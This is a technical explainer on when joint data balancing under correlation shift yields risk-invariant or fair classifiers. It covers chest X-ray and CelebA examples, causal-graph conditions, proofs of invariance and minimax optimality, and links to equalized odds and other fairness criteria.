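# When training on balanced data gives an invariant or fair classifier under correlation shift

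## Labels, attributes and balanced data: the terms of the problem

Data balancing resamples or reweights a classifier's training data until the label to be predicted is no longer associated with some other attribute of the examples, such as a patient's sex or the background of a photograph. The aim is a classifier that does not use the attribute to predict the label. The method is simple and popular, but its results are mixed. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which rebalancing made classifiers fairer and others in which it had no effect or did harm. The paper adds that the outcome is hard to predict without a causal account of the data or a direct experiment.

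Chest X-rays provide a standard example. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They kept patients with pneumonia and patients with no finding, then dropped many of the women without pneumonia. In the resulting sample, 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women, and 90% of those without it were men. About four in five women in the sample therefore had pneumonia, compared with fewer than one in twenty men.

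A network can easily exploit such a pattern, because sex is visible in the image. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, found that a network could identify a patient's sex from one X-ray with an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. The pneumonia network of Makar and D'Amour did well on new patients with the same skew, but its performance fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, reported figures for a very similar experiment, in which 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.71 on test data with the training skew and 0.62 on data with no skew. The standard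 errors over five runs are about 0.065 each, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

In the extreme case, a classifier uses only sex, predicting that every woman has pneumonia and every man is healthy. It would be right 90% of the time on Makar and D'Amour's sample. Its accuracy would fall to 50% where sex and pneumonia are unrelated, and to 10% where the pattern is reversed.

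Some correlations can be useful to a classifier. As Jabbour and colleagues point out, older adults are generally at greater risk of pneumonia, and a classifier that uses age may perform better wherever that holds. Someone has to decide which correlations might change, and which the classifier should ignore even if they persist.

### Risk and shift

Let X be the classifier's input, Y the label and Z the attribute. In the example, X is the image, Y = 1 means pneumonia and Z = 1 means that the patient is a woman. The training distribution P(X,Y,Z) is the joint distribution from which the unbalanced data come. Z is known for each training example, but the classifier receives only X.

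A classifier f turns X into a prediction f(X), usually an estimated probability that Y = 1. The loss ℓ(f(X),Y) is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The logistic loss, for instance, is minus the logarithm of the probability that f gave to the true label. The risk of f on P is its expected loss,

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X),Y)],

or in plain words the average penalty per example over the population P. The optimal classifier on P is the one with the lowest risk there.

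A shift family is the set of distributions on which someone may later use the classifier. The family that matters most for balancing is the correlation shift, which Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define as all distributions of the form

P′(X,Y,Z) = P(X|Y,Z) P′(Z|Y) P(Y), for any P′(Z|Y).

The prevalence of pneumonia stays fixed, and so does the distribution of X-rays within each combination of sex and diagnosis. Only the shares of women among patients with and without pneumonia may change, and they may take any value. Makar and D'Amour drew six test sets from this family, in which women made up between 10% and 95% of the pneumonia patients.

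The definition holds P(Y) fixed because a change in how common the label is will alter a classifier's risk even when Y and Z are unrelated (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021, *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*).

A classifier is risk-invariant over a shift family if

R_P′(f) = R_P″(f) for every pair P′, P″ in the family.

A risk-invariant classifier has the same expected loss whatever the correlation between label and attribute. Risk invariance is not enough on its own. A classifier that gives every patient a 30% chance of pneumonia is useless, yet it is risk-invariant under correlation shift because its loss depends only on P(Y). The goal is therefore a risk-invariant classifier that also has the lowest risk on each distribution in the family.

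Usage varies between papers. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, say that a correlation shift has occurred whenever the Pearson correlation between Y and Z differs between two datasets. For two binary variables that coefficient is

ρ = [P(Y=1,Z=1) P(Y=0,Z=0) − P(Y=1,Z=0) P(Y=0,Z=1)] / √[P(Y=1) P(Y=0) P(Z=1) P(Z=0)].

This definition allows P(X|Y,Z) and P(Y) to change, so it includes shifts that the family above excludes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) uses the closely related term in its title for a change in how common the label is within each group. From here on, correlation shift has the meaning given by Schrouff and colleagues unless stated otherwise.

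### Class, group and joint balancing

"Balancing" can mean three operations. Class balancing makes all values of Y equally frequent, and group balancing does the same for Z. Only joint balancing addresses the correlation, by making Y and Z independent. Class balancing gives every example with the same label the same weight, so it leaves P(Z|Y) unchanged, and in some datasets it makes the attribute's distribution more uneven.

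Joint balancing gives each example the weight

w(y,z) = P(Y=y) P(Z=z) / P(Y=y,Z=z),

which is the frequency that its combination of label and attribute would have under independence, divided by the frequency that it does have. Multiplying P by these weights produces the balanced distribution

Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X|Y,Z) P(Y) P(Z).

Q differs from P only in the sizes of the label-attribute cells. It keeps the overall frequency of each label and each attribute value, and the distribution of examples within each cell. Q is the member of the correlation-shift family in which P′(Z|Y) = P(Z). Makar and colleagues call it the unconfounded distribution.

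In a sample of 1,000 examples where P(Y=1) = P(Z=1) = 0.5 and the attribute Z agrees with the label Y 90% of the time, the Pearson correlation between Z and Y is 0.8.

| Cell | P(Y,Z) | P(Y)P(Z) | Weight | Examples | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y=1, Z=1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.556 | 450 | 250 |
| Y=1, Z=0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Y=0, Z=1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Y=0, Z=0 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.556 | 450 | 250 |

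The labels and the attributes are each already split evenly in this sample, so class balancing and group balancing would change nothing. After joint balancing, the attribute Z gives no information about the label Y.

There are several ways to get from the sample to Q. One can discard examples from the large cells until every cell has 50, which leaves 200. One can duplicate the examples in the small cells nine times over, for 1,800 in all. One can draw a new sample of 1,000 with replacement, with chances proportional to the weights, so that each rare example turns up about five times. Or one can leave the data alone and multiply each example's loss by its weight. The last works because

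R_Q(f) = E_P[w(Y,Z) ℓ(f(X),Y)],

so the weighted average loss over the original data estimates the risk on Q. All four procedures aim at the same distribution. They differ in how much data they use and how noisy the result is, and networks trained in these different ways may end up behaving differently.

In the X-ray sample of Makar and D'Amour, where labels are unevenly distributed, the formula gives a weight of 6.6 to each man with pneumonia, 3.4 to each healthy woman, 0.73 to each healthy man and 0.38 to each woman with pneumonia. Weighting keeps the overall pneumonia rate at 30% and makes it the same for women and men. To reach Q only by discarding patients, one would keep every man with pneumonia and keep the other patients at rates proportional to their weights, which retains about 15% of the sample.

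Many studies instead make all the cells the same size. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) call this group balancing in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, where a "group" is a combination of label and attribute. One of their datasets is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the label is blond hair and the attribute is sex. The smallest cell, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 images, so cutting every cell to that size leaves 5,548 images. This makes hair colour independent of sex, but it also raises the share of blond people from 15% to 50%. Equal cells give Q only when P(Y) and P(Z) were uniform to begin with. Otherwise the result has a different P(Y) and falls outside the correlation-shift family, which matters when comparing such experiments with the theory.

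The weights have a longer history in fairness research than in robustness research. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call the method "reweighing" and credit an earlier paper with the idea. In their example, four of five men and two of five women who applied for a job were accepted. An accepted woman gets weight 1.5, a rejected woman 0.67, an accepted man 0.75 and a rejected man 2, which makes the weighted acceptance rate 60% for both sexes. For learning algorithms that cannot handle weights, they propose resampling the four cells to the same proportions. They also offer a variant, preferential sampling, that duplicates or removes borderline cases first. This variant alters P(X|Y,Z), so it does not lead to Q. AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness, includes reweighing. In research on shortcuts, meaning features that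 are easy to learn but predict the label only while an unstable association lasts, Makar and colleagues use the same formula for importance weights, which are used to estimate averages over one population from a sample of another. The same weights do not necessarily achieve both Kamiran and Calders's goal of predictions uncorrelated with sex or ethnicity and Makar and colleagues' goal of a risk that stays the same when the correlation changes.

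### Causal graphs and the parts of the input

Whether a classifier trained on Q ignores the attribute depends on how X, Y and Z came to be related, which is usually drawn as a causal graph. An arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. If an unobserved variable U has arrows to both A and B, it is a common cause, and A and B will be correlated although neither affects the other. The correlation disappears among cases with the same value of U. If A and B both have arrows into C, then C is a collider on the path between them. If A and B are otherwise unrelated, they become correlated among cases with the same value of C, because when one is absent the other must account for C.

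These patterns are enough to read independences off a graph. A and B are independent given a set of known variables if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A path is blocked if it passes through a known variable that is not a collider on that path, or if it contains a collider that is unknown and has no known effects.

Selecting which data to include can also create correlations. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will be correlated in the dataset even if they are uncorrelated among all films. The X-ray sample is another example, because whether a patient was left out depended on both sex and diagnosis.

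Veitch and colleagues also divided the input into three parts, and Schrouff and colleagues adopt this division with small changes. Core features are connected with the label, and with the attribute only through the label or a spurious link. Attribute features carry the attribute and have no causal link with the label. Entangled features have causal links with both. In Schrouff and colleagues' example of a bear photograph, the core features are the animal's shape and the attribute features are the snow or grass behind it. The fur colour is entangled because it depends on both the species and where the animal lives. The classifier receives pixels or words, and the division is an assumption about what they contain, since nobody observes the parts separately.

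A task is anti-causal if the label causes the core features, and causal if the core features cause the label. Pneumonia produces the shadows on an X-ray, so diagnosis from images is anti-causal. Predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful is causal, because the text comes first and the votes respond to it. The type of data does not settle the matter: Veitch and colleagues treat the prediction of a film's star rating from the text of the review as anti-causal, on the view that the reviewer's opinion shapes the words. With a common cause U behind the correlation and no entangled features, the two graphs are:

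- anti-causal: core features ← Y ← U → Z → attribute features
- causal: core features → Y ← U → Z → attribute features

The causal and anti-causal graphs differ by one arrow, so they imply different independences. In the anti-causal graph, the only path from the core features to the attribute Z runs through the label Y, which is not a collider, so the core features are independent of Z given Y. For example, among pneumonia patients, the signs of the disease itself are unrelated to sex. In the causal graph, Y is a collider, so the core features are independent of Z overall but dependent on it given Y.

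Veitch and colleagues give an example of the causal case. Suppose that people who buy books write more positive reviews than other customers and click "helpful" more readily. Let Z be the sentiment of the review. Over all reviews, a text's informativeness may be unrelated to its sentiment. Among reviews with many helpful votes, however, an uninformative one probably got its votes because it is about a book, so it is probably positive. Joint balancing computes its weights from both Y and Z, so it matters a good deal whether informativeness is independent of sentiment over all reviews or among reviews with the same Y.

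Entangled features complicate both graphs. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, and the added detail may make it more helpful, so that sentiment affects the label through the text. Whether a classifier should use that route depends on its purpose. Makar and D'Amour assume that entanglement is slight in their case, because pneumonia looks much the same in women and men. They contrast this with electrocardiograms, in which the same heart condition looks very different in children and adults.

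### Fairness criteria and overlap

When Z is a social group, researchers often ask for a particular independence between prediction and group. Three such criteria recur:

- Equalized odds, or separation: f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Among patients with pneumonia, women and men receive the same distribution of scores, and likewise among healthy patients.
- Demographic parity: f(X) ⊥ Z. Women as a whole and men as a whole receive the same distribution of scores.
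- Predictive parity: Y ⊥ Z | f(X). Among patients with the same score, women and men are equally likely to have pneumonia.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". In experiments, researchers often test a weaker condition than the definition requires. Makar and D'Amour, for example, compare the average scores of women and men within each label, but two groups can have equal averages and still differ in the spread of their scores.

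Each criterion is defined on a population, so the same classifier can satisfy it on one and violate it on another. For example, a perfect detector, with f(X) = Y, satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity on the skewed X-ray sample. It fails demographic parity there because it flags 79% of the women and 5% of the men. On the balanced distribution Q, the same detector flags 30% of each group and meets all three criteria.

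Before any question of causation arises, joint balancing requires that every combination of label and attribute with positive probability under P(Y)P(Z) also have positive probability under P(Y,Z). This condition, called overlap, means in practice that every label-attribute cell occurs in the training data. If the sample contained no men with pneumonia, the weight for that cell would require dividing by zero, and no reweighting of the other patients could show how pneumonia looks in a man. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks on data without overlap, where attribute and diagnosis were perfectly correlated, and the networks often predicted the attribute instead of the disease. Even when overlap holds, some cells can be nearly empty. If the attribute in the table above agreed with the label 99% of the time instead of 90%, the two rare cells would hold five examples each out of 1,000, each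 with a weight of 50.

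## Proofs that balancing gives invariant risk

### Risk as an average over cells

If every label-attribute cell occurs in the training data, a classifier's risk on any distribution in the correlation-shift family is a weighted average of a few fixed numbers. Let

r(y,z) = E[ℓ(f(X),Y) | Y=y, Z=z]

be the expected loss of f within one cell, for example among women with pneumonia. Correlation shift leaves P(X|Y,Z) unchanged, so these cell risks are the same on every P′ in the family. Only the weights differ:

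R_P′(f) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_z P′(z|y) r(y,z).

The identity implies that a classifier is risk-invariant under correlation shift if and only if, for each label y, r(y,z) is the same for every z. The classifier may do worse on pneumonia patients than on healthy ones, but its expected loss must be the same for women and men within each group.

If r(y,z) equals a common value r(y) for every z, then the risk is Σ_y P(y) r(y) because the inner weights sum to one, and this does not involve P′. Conversely, suppose f has the same risk on every distribution in the family. For any label y and attribute values a and b, the family contains two distributions that agree on every other label, where Z always equals a among examples with label y in the first and always equals b in the second. Their risks differ by P(y)[r(y,a) − r(y,b)]. This difference must be zero, so r(y,a) = r(y,b).

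Makar and D'Amour use the identity to prove that equalized odds implies risk invariance. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove an if-and-only-if result of the same form for yes-or-no predictions. Let q(z,y) be the share of a cell that the classifier labels positive, and let π be the share of examples with label y that have Z = 1. The share of positive predictions among all examples with label y is then

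q(0,y) + π [q(1,y) − q(0,y)],

a straight line in π that is flat only when the two groups have equal rates. If the loss simply counts errors, each cell risk is either q(z,y) or one minus it, so their condition and the criterion above coincide. For a loss on probabilities, such as the logistic loss, they can come apart.

The cell risks also show how far a classifier is from invariance. The gap between its highest and lowest risk on the family is

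Σ_y P(y) [max_z r(y,z) − min_z r(y,z)].

Both results rely on P′(Z|Y) varying separately for each label. Makar and D'Amour's six test sets moved the two labels together: when women made up a share μ of the pneumonia patients, they made up 1 − μ of the healthy ones. Along that line the risk is constant whenever

P(Y=1) [r(1,1) − r(1,0)] = P(Y=0) [r(0,1) − r(0,0)].

A classifier could therefore have a higher loss for women than for men at both labels and still have the same average loss on all six test sets, if the two gaps were in the right proportion. But its average loss would be higher in a hospital where women were the majority of both the sick and the healthy patients.

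### Balancing on the anti-causal graph

The criterion applies to any classifier. Makar and colleagues proved that balancing produces a classifier that meets it when the data come from an anti-causal graph. Write C for the core features and N for everything else in the input. Their assumptions are:

- The label Y and the attribute Z together generate the input X. They are correlated, but neither affects the other.
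- Y affects X only through C.
- C is a function of X, so a classifier could in principle compute it.
- Overlap holds.

Their Proposition 1 states that the classifier with the lowest risk on the balanced distribution Q depends on X only through C, and that no risk-invariant classifier has a lower risk than this one on any member of the family.

The proof has three steps. In the training distribution P, the label and the image are connected both through the core features and through the correlation between Y and Z. On Q that correlation is gone, so once C is known the rest of the image carries no further information about the label:

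Q(Y=1|X) = Q(Y=1|C).

The classifier with the lowest logistic loss on Q predicts this probability. In the graph, C is independent of Z given Y, so any score computed from C is also independent of Z given Y. The cell risks therefore do not vary with z, and the classifier is risk-invariant. If another risk-invariant classifier had a lower risk on one member of the family, it would have that same lower risk on every member, including Q. This is impossible because the balanced classifier has the lowest possible risk on Q.

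The assumption that C is a function of X is easy to overlook. If women's X-rays were blurrier than men's, the signs of pneumonia would be harder to read in them, and no classifier could compute C equally well for both sexes. The lowest-risk classifier on Q would no longer be a function of C.

Under these assumptions, P(Y=1|C) is the same on every member of the family. Ordinary training on the core features C alone would give the right classifier without balancing. Balancing is useful because nobody can extract C from the rest of the image.

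Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use the same graph for text, for example biographies in which occupation is the label and gender the attribute. They add the assumption that the text fully reveals the attribute. The ordinary classifier, trained on P, then differs from the invariant one by a simple term:

log-odds of P(Y=1|X) = log-odds of P(Y=1|C) + log[P(Z=z|Y=1) / P(Z=z|Y=0)].

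If sex were perfectly visible in the skewed X-ray sample, the ordinary classifier would multiply a woman's odds of pneumonia by nine (0.9/0.1) and divide a man's by nine. The odds for a woman and a man with identical signs of disease would then differ by a factor of 81. Joint balancing makes P(Z|Y) the same for both labels, so the extra term becomes zero.

The formula also suggests another way to obtain the invariant classifier. Matton and colleagues use a language model to rewrite each text once for each possible value of the attribute, then average the ordinary classifier's predictions over the versions. If the weights are P(Z=z|C), the average equals P(Y=1|C) by the law of total probability. But these weights depend on the training distribution, so recovering them without the training data requires further assumptions.

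### Conditions that do not mention a graph

Schrouff and colleagues replace the graph with two conditions on Q. They assume a loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, for which the lowest-risk classifier is f(X) = E_Q[Y|X], and for a binary label this is Q(Y=1|X). The conditions of their Proposition 4.2 are:

- Independence: C ⊥ Z | Y in Q.
- Sufficiency: E_Q[Y|X] = E_Q[Y|C].

If both hold, f is risk-invariant. By sufficiency, f(X) is some function of C alone. For any P′ in the family,

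P′(C|Y) = Σ_z P′(C|Y,z) P′(z|Y) = Σ_z Q(C|Y,z) P′(z|Y) = Q(C|Y).

The middle equality holds because all members of the family have the same distribution within each cell, and the last equality uses independence. P′ and Q also have the same P(Y), so the pair (C,Y) has the same joint distribution under both. The loss of f depends only on that pair, so its average is the same under P′ and Q.

Sufficiency keeps the classifier from using the background or anything else in N. Independence ensures that the features it does use have the same distribution across groups with the same label. The theorem needs a single summary C of the input that meets both conditions, because either one alone can be met trivially. Sufficiency would hold if C were the entire input, even for a classifier that relied heavily on the background, and independence would hold for any f if C were a constant.

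The proof does not use the causal meaning of C. A causal graph is one reason to believe the two conditions hold, but other reasons would suffice.

Nobody samples from Q directly, so Schrouff and colleagues also give conditions on the training distribution. Their Corollary 4.3 requires:

- N ⊥ {Y, C} | Z in P. Given the attribute, the rest of the input is unrelated to the label and the core features.
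- C ⊥ Z | Y in P. Given the label, the core features are unrelated to the attribute.

The requirement that C be independent of Z given Y carries over to Q at once, because P and Q agree within cells. The requirement on N delivers sufficiency. Together they let Q factor as

Q(C,N,Y,Z) = P(N|Z) P(C|Y) P(Y) P(Z),

and summing over z gives

Q(C,N,Y) = P(C|Y) P(Y) Σ_z P(N|z) P(z).

The last factor contains N but not Y, so N says nothing about the label once C is known. The same sum before balancing is

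P(C,N,Y) = P(C|Y) Σ_z P(N|z) P(Y,z).

Here the sum contains both N and Y, which is why a snowy background predicts a polar bear. Joint balancing replaces P(Y,z) with P(Y)P(z), so P(Y) factors out of the sum.

An analyst who knows which columns are core can check the corollary's conditions in tabular data, where every feature has its own column, but has to assume them for images. Schrouff and colleagues expect the conditions to hold for anti-causal tasks with a purely spurious correlation. Most causal tasks violate C ⊥ Z | Y.

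### Sufficient but not necessary

Schrouff and colleagues note that the corollary's conditions are not necessary. A small change to the calculation shows one way to relax them. Suppose that N depends on the core features as well as on the attribute, but not on the label once both are known: N ⊥ Y | {C, Z}. The sum over z becomes

Q(C,N,Y) = P(C|Y) P(Y) Σ_z P(N|C,z) P(z).

The last factor still does not contain Y, so sufficiency holds. An animal's shadow is such a feature. It is entangled because its outline depends on both the animal's shape and the ground beneath, but it gives no information about the species beyond what the shape gives. Makar and colleagues' graph allows such features because C and Z can jointly affect the image. Entanglement is a problem when the label affects a feature through a path that bypasses C.

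Proposition 4.2 is also stronger than invariance requires, because cell risks can be equal even when predictions are distributed differently. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men in a balanced population have pneumonia, and that the X-ray reveals the patient's sex. For men, the X-ray also gives a sign that agrees with the true diagnosis 80% of the time. For women, it settles the diagnosis in 28% of cases and gives no information about it in the rest. The lowest-risk classifier then assigns men probabilities of pneumonia of 0.8 or 0.2, and assigns women 1, 0 or 0.5. Its average logistic loss is about 0.50 in all four cells, so it is risk-invariant for that loss. Risk invariance always depends on the loss, however, and this classifier's accuracy is 80% for men and 64% for women, so its error rate changes with the mix of patients.

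### What "optimal" means

Proposition 4.2 also states that the balanced classifier has the lowest risk on every member of the family. The last step of the proof is that f has the lowest risk on Q and the same risk on P′ as on Q, so it has the lowest risk on P′.

This step fails if read literally. f has the same risk on P′ and Q, but a competing classifier may not. Where the attribute predicts the label well, a classifier that uses the attribute can have lower risk than f. Makar and D'Amour acknowledge that the best classifier for the training distribution generally violates equalized odds, so a classifier that satisfies equalized odds must be somewhat less accurate there.

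Two weaker claims are true, and both follow from the fact that Q itself belongs to the family. Let f be the balanced classifier. If a competitor g is risk-invariant, then for every P′

R_P′(g) = R_Q(g) ≥ R_Q(f) = R_P′(f).

So f is the best of the risk-invariant classifiers on every member of the family. This is how Makar and colleagues define "optimal risk-invariant", and Matton and colleagues follow them. For any competitor g, risk-invariant or not,

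max_P′ R_P′(g) ≥ R_Q(g) ≥ R_Q(f) = max_P′ R_P′(f).

So f is minimax, meaning that no classifier has a lower worst-case risk over the family. If no member of the family attains the maximum risk, the worst-case risk is the least upper bound of the risks. These inequalities hold whenever Q is in the family, f has the lowest risk on Q, and f is risk-invariant.

A classifier specialised to a different correlation between label and attribute can do better than f under that correlation. The lowest achievable risk on P′ is at most R_P′(f), which equals R_Q(f), the lowest achievable risk on Q. The balanced distribution Q is therefore the hardest member of the family, or tied for hardest.

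Related minimax results hold under other assumptions. According to Makar and D'Amour, Veitch and colleagues proved one in the purely spurious anti-causal case, for the best classifier among those whose predictions would not change if only the attribute changed. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives a result for a much wider family of shifts, in which only the relation between the label and a chosen set of features stays fixed and the distribution of the inputs can change almost arbitrarily. If the worst-case risk is finite, the best predictor from those features is also minimax over this family. The result covers classification losses and extends earlier work by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. If the chosen features are the core features, the balanced classifier keeps its worst-case guarantee under these wider shifts, although its risk may no longer be constant.

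The common practice of making all cells the same size can also give a classifier that is invariant but not optimal. If the corollary's conditions hold, a classifier trained on equal cells still depends only on C, and its risk is the same on the whole family. But it has learned the wrong P(Y). In the CelebA portraits, the inflated share of blond people adds about 1.7 to the log-odds of "blond" for every image. The classifier would not be the best risk-invariant classifier until someone subtracted that constant. Changing the frequency of the attribute does not cause this problem. Any distribution with independent Y and Z, the original P(Y) and the original distribution within each cell leads to the same classifier, provided that every attribute value still occurs.

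### A worked example

In the population from the earlier table of weights, the label Y and the attribute Z are each evenly split and agree 90% of the time. Suppose the classifier has two binary features. The core feature C matches Y with probability 0.8, and the attribute feature N matches Z with probability 0.95. C is independent of Z given Y, and N is independent of everything else given Z, so both conditions of Corollary 4.3 hold.

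In the training distribution, N matches the label with probability

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

The attribute feature N therefore predicts the label better than the core feature C. N contributes ±log(0.86/0.14) ≈ ±1.8 to the log-odds, and C contributes ±log(0.8/0.2) ≈ ±1.4. When they disagree, the ordinary classifier follows N, so its yes-or-no predictions depend only on N and are right 86% of the time.

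If the correlation reverses, so that Z agrees with Y only 10% of the time, N matches the label with probability

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14,

and the classifier's accuracy falls to 14%. The cell risks explain the drop. The ordinary classifier errs on 5% of examples where attribute and label agree, and on 95% of those where they disagree.

On Q, the attribute agrees with the label half the time, so N matches the label with probability 0.5 and doesn't help predict it. The balanced classifier therefore predicts the label that C indicates. It errs on 20% of examples in every cell, so its accuracy is 80% whatever the correlation.

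| P(Z=Y) | Ordinary accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Best possible accuracy | Ordinary logistic loss | Balanced logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.22 | 0.50 |

The balanced classifier has the highest possible accuracy only when P(Z=Y) lies between 1/6 and 5/6, so "optimal" cannot mean most accurate at every value of P(Z=Y), as the column of best possible accuracies shows. At 0.9 the ordinary classifier is more accurate, and at 0.1 so is a classifier that predicts the opposite of N, which is right 86% of the time.

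The ordinary classifier is more accurate than the balanced one if the attribute continues to agree with the label more than 83% of the time. Balancing lowers accuracy by six percentage points if the correlation stays at 0.9 and raises it by 66 if the correlation reverses.

These figures are for the classifier with the lowest risk on each distribution. A network fitted to a finite sample may differ from that classifier, and Schrouff and colleagues state a separate condition for that case.

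### Balancing on an attribute that nobody recorded

Joint balancing needs Z for every training example. Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, consider the case where Z is unobserved but the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals or different styles of picture. In every environment the input is

X = F(Y,Z) + noise,

where F is the same function throughout and Z is a vector of n hidden numbers. The relation between Z and Y differs between environments, and so does P(Y), so their family is larger than correlation shift. Their balanced distribution makes Y independent of Z and all m labels equally common.

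Their Theorem 2.4 states that the best classifier for the balanced distribution is minimax over all environments. It rests on three assumptions:

- F is one-to-one, so the input without noise would determine both the label and the hidden attribute.
- The noise that obscures the label is independent of the noise that obscures the attribute. Wang and colleagues take this to imply that Y ⊥ Z | X on the balanced distribution.
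- The environments are diverse. For every environment where Y and Z are dependent, there is another in which its best classifier does worse than guessing all labels with equal probability.

Guessing has a loss of log m in every environment. The proof shows that the balanced classifier's loss in any environment is log m minus a nonnegative term, so it never does worse than guessing. By the diversity assumption, the best classifier for a correlated environment does worse than guessing in at least one environment, so its worst-case loss is higher than the balanced classifier's.

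The argument is narrower than the one-line proof for correlation shift. It compares the balanced classifier only with classifiers that are best for some environment in the family. It also does not cover environments in which Y and Z are independent but the labels are not equally common, and the theorem can fail in that case. Suppose that three classes lie in a row, so that the middle one is easy to confuse with both neighbours. A classifier trained on equal class frequencies has its highest loss on the middle class, so its risk is high in an environment consisting mostly of that class. Training on data in which Y and Z are still independent but the middle class is slightly more common gives a lower worst-case risk. Requiring equal class frequencies in every environment would remove the problem.

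The diversity assumption is strong too. In the worked example, a classifier trained where P(Z=Y) = 0.9 has a logistic loss of 1.22 where P(Z=Y) = 0.1, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing. But a classifier trained where P(Z=Y) = 0.6 relies only a little on N, and its loss never exceeds 0.62, so the assumption fails. The balanced classifier is still minimax under correlation shift in that case, by the one-line proof. The theorem also doesn't guarantee invariance, because the independence Y ⊥ Z | X allows examples with one attribute value to be harder to classify than examples with another. Sketches, for instance, may be harder to classify than photographs.

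To balance on Z, one must first infer it. With a single environment, different combinations of hidden attribute and function F could explain the same inputs equally well. Wang and colleagues fit a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to explain data through hidden variables, to all the training environments at once. Their Theorem 3.3 gives conditions under which a perfect fit recovers Z:

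- F is one-to-one, and the noise has a known density and does not completely blot out any range of detail in the signal. (Formally, its characteristic function is zero only on a set of measure zero.)
- Given the label and the environment, the n components of Z are independent, and each follows an exponential-family distribution with k sufficient statistics. A normal distribution, for example, has two.
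- Those statistics are differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent.
- There are nk + 1 label-environment pairs whose parameters differ enough for the nk differences from the first pair to form an invertible matrix.

The last condition sets a minimum number of environments. With three normally distributed hidden components, nk + 1 is seven, so a task with two labels needs at least four environments. The theorem recovers the statistics of Z up to an invertible linear transformation. That is enough for balancing, which needs the probability of each label given Z, not Z in its original units.

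Wang and colleagues then balance by matching instead of weighting. For each training example, they compute the probability of every label given its inferred Z, and pick examples with other labels whose probabilities are the same or as close as possible. If each example gets one exact match from every other class, all labels are equally likely given Z. With only a matches per example, chosen from the m − 1 other classes, the probability of a label given Z becomes

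[a/(m−1) + (m−1−a)/(m−1) × P(Y|Z)] / (a+1)

within each environment. In a ten-class problem with one match per example, a label that had probability 0.9 given Z still has probability 0.46, far above the 0.1 of full balance. Taking more matches removes more of the dependence, but exact matches are rare, and each additional match tends to be a poorer one.

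## Proofs about fairness: which criteria hold, and on which population

### Equalized odds and constant risk

Risk invariance under correlation shift requires equal cell risks across attribute groups for each label. With a binary label, yes-or-no predictions and the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, this condition is equivalent to equalized odds. Let the true-positive rate TPR_z be the share of sick patients in group z whom the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate FPR_z the share of healthy patients in that group whom it flags. The cell risks are 1 − TPR_z for sick patients and FPR_z for healthy ones, so both properties require TPR_1 = TPR_0 and FPR_1 = FPR_0.

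The gap between the highest and lowest risk on the family becomes

P(Y=1) |TPR_1 − TPR_0| + P(Y=0) |FPR_1 − FPR_0|.

If 30% of patients have pneumonia, and the groups differ by ten percentage points in true-positive rate and five in false-positive rate, the error rate can vary by 6.5 points.

The equivalence fails with three or more labels. For example, a classifier might mistake wolves for dogs in snow and, equally often, for foxes on grass. Its error rate would be the same on both backgrounds even though its predictions would depend on the background.

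For scores, equalized odds implies risk invariance. Makar and D'Amour state this as Proposition 1 and describe the two conditions as nearly equivalent in practice. The converse fails in the earlier example, where women and men have equal logistic losses but differently distributed scores. Comparing mean scores would show little of that difference, because the mean among pneumonia patients is 0.68 for men and 0.64 for women. However, a score satisfies equalized odds if and only if, at every threshold, the resulting yes-or-no classifier has an error rate that stays constant under correlation shift.

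Makar and D'Amour also prove (Proposition 2) that on their anti-causal graph, the risk-invariant classifier with the lowest risk, which uses only the core features C, satisfies equalized odds on every distribution in the family. They use this result to answer the common objection that fairness constraints reduce performance. They argue that the constraints do reduce performance on the training distribution, but that a hospital that expects the correlation to change has reason to want equalized odds even if it cares only about performance.

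Veitch and colleagues derived equalized odds from the stronger property that a prediction would stay the same if only the attribute changed. Makar and D'Amour avoid that property because it is unclear what it means to change a patient's sex and nothing else. Equalized odds and risk invariance can both be measured without answering that question.

### Three criteria at once on the balanced distribution

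Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing can deliver demographic parity and predictive parity as well. They assume that C ⊥ Z | Y in the training distribution P, which is one of the conditions used to prove invariance. On the balanced distribution Q, it then follows that:

- C ⊥ Z, which is demographic parity for the core features (Proposition B.1)
- Y ⊥ Z | C, which is predictive parity (Proposition B.3)
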